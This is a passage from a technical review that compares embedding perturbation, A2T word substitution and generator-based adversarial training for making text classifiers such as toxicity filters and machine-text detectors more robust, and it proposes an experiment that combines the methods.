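Engineers can read generated attacks, a practical advantage that the table doesn't show. If a toxicity filter's new training examples all contain the same misspelled insult, an engineer can see the pattern, correct wrong labels and add a spelling rule. An engineer can't read a list of shifted vectors this way, so if training on them makes the filter worse, it is much harder to find out why.

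### When each approach should win

Embedding perturbation is the natural choice when the defender mainly wants better accuracy on ordinary text and has little compute. It improved clean accuracy in most of the experiments by Miyato, FreeLB and SMART. The case for it as a defence is strongest when a small classifier works on sentence embeddings from a frozen encoder, the setup Liu and colleagues tested. The evidence is mixed for fine-tuned classifiers that face word substitutions, so a defender would have to measure the benefit on their own classifier.

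If attackers mostly swap words, A2T is a reasonable method to try first. Yoo and Qi tested it against four attacks it had not trained on, and the results were good on long reviews but weak on short texts. They did not compare it with embedding perturbation, so its advantage over that method against word swaps is likely but unproven.

A trained generator should be better when attackers restructure whole sentences, add irrelevant material or change the style, because the other two methods can't produce such texts during training. But none of the three studies tests this, and in the closest result, from the frozen-encoder detector, paraphrases did only slightly better than perturbations. The generator also has to write attacks that are worth training on, and the experiments on imitating human attackers showed that a high success rate doesn't guarantee this.

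How easily an edit changes the correct label can determine which method to use, even before their effects on robustness are compared. In machine-text detection, the label stays correct after any machine rewrite, so a generator can edit freely. In a task where one word can change the answer, such as detecting duplicate questions, free rewriting may need so much checking that small perturbations or strict synonym swaps are a better use of the same resources. This reasoning is based on how the methods work, and no experiment here measures when the extra checking outweighs the benefit of a wider range of edits.

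Training a generator to attack may also be unnecessary. The detector study got most of its benefit from paraphrases that a general-purpose language model wrote once, with no knowledge of the detector's mistakes. A defender could start with such paraphrases and train a generator only if a new attacker still succeeds too often. Yoo and Qi's control experiment suggests that targeting the classifier's errors would help further, but perhaps by only a few points against attacks of a different kind.

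### Combining the methods

GenerAT and GREATER's attacker combine the two approaches by using perturbed embeddings to choose real words. The approaches can also be combined more directly by training the classifier, in one update, on a clean review, a generated rewrite of it, and the rewrite's embeddings after a small step that increases the classifier's loss. The rewrite covers a large change in wording, while the perturbation adds a small region around the rewrite.

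An engineer should check each rewrite's label first and perturb only the rewrites whose label is still correct. If the generator has turned a positive review into a negative one, perturbing it spreads the wrong label over the whole region around it. The perturbation adds about one forward and one backward pass per rewrite, which is little compared with training the generator.

To save compute, training could perturb embeddings in every update but add new generated text only once per pass through the data, as A2T does with its substitutions. The perturbations would keep up with changes in the classifier, but the generated texts would gradually become outdated between rounds. It is an open question whether the perturbations could make up for that, because they can't reproduce the generator's larger edits.

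None of the three studies tests such a combination. A test would compare four versions of the same classifier, trained with neither method, with each method alone, and with both. All four should use the same total compute, so that the combined version can't do better just by training longer. Zhao and Mao used this four-way layout for the two parts of GenerAT. Separately, the parts gained 4.2 and 6.8 points, which add up to 11.0, and together they gained 13.2. If generated text and embedding perturbation correct different mistakes, their gains should add up in a similar way. If the combined classifier were no harder for a new generator to fool than the one trained on generated text alone, the perturbations would not justify their extra passes.
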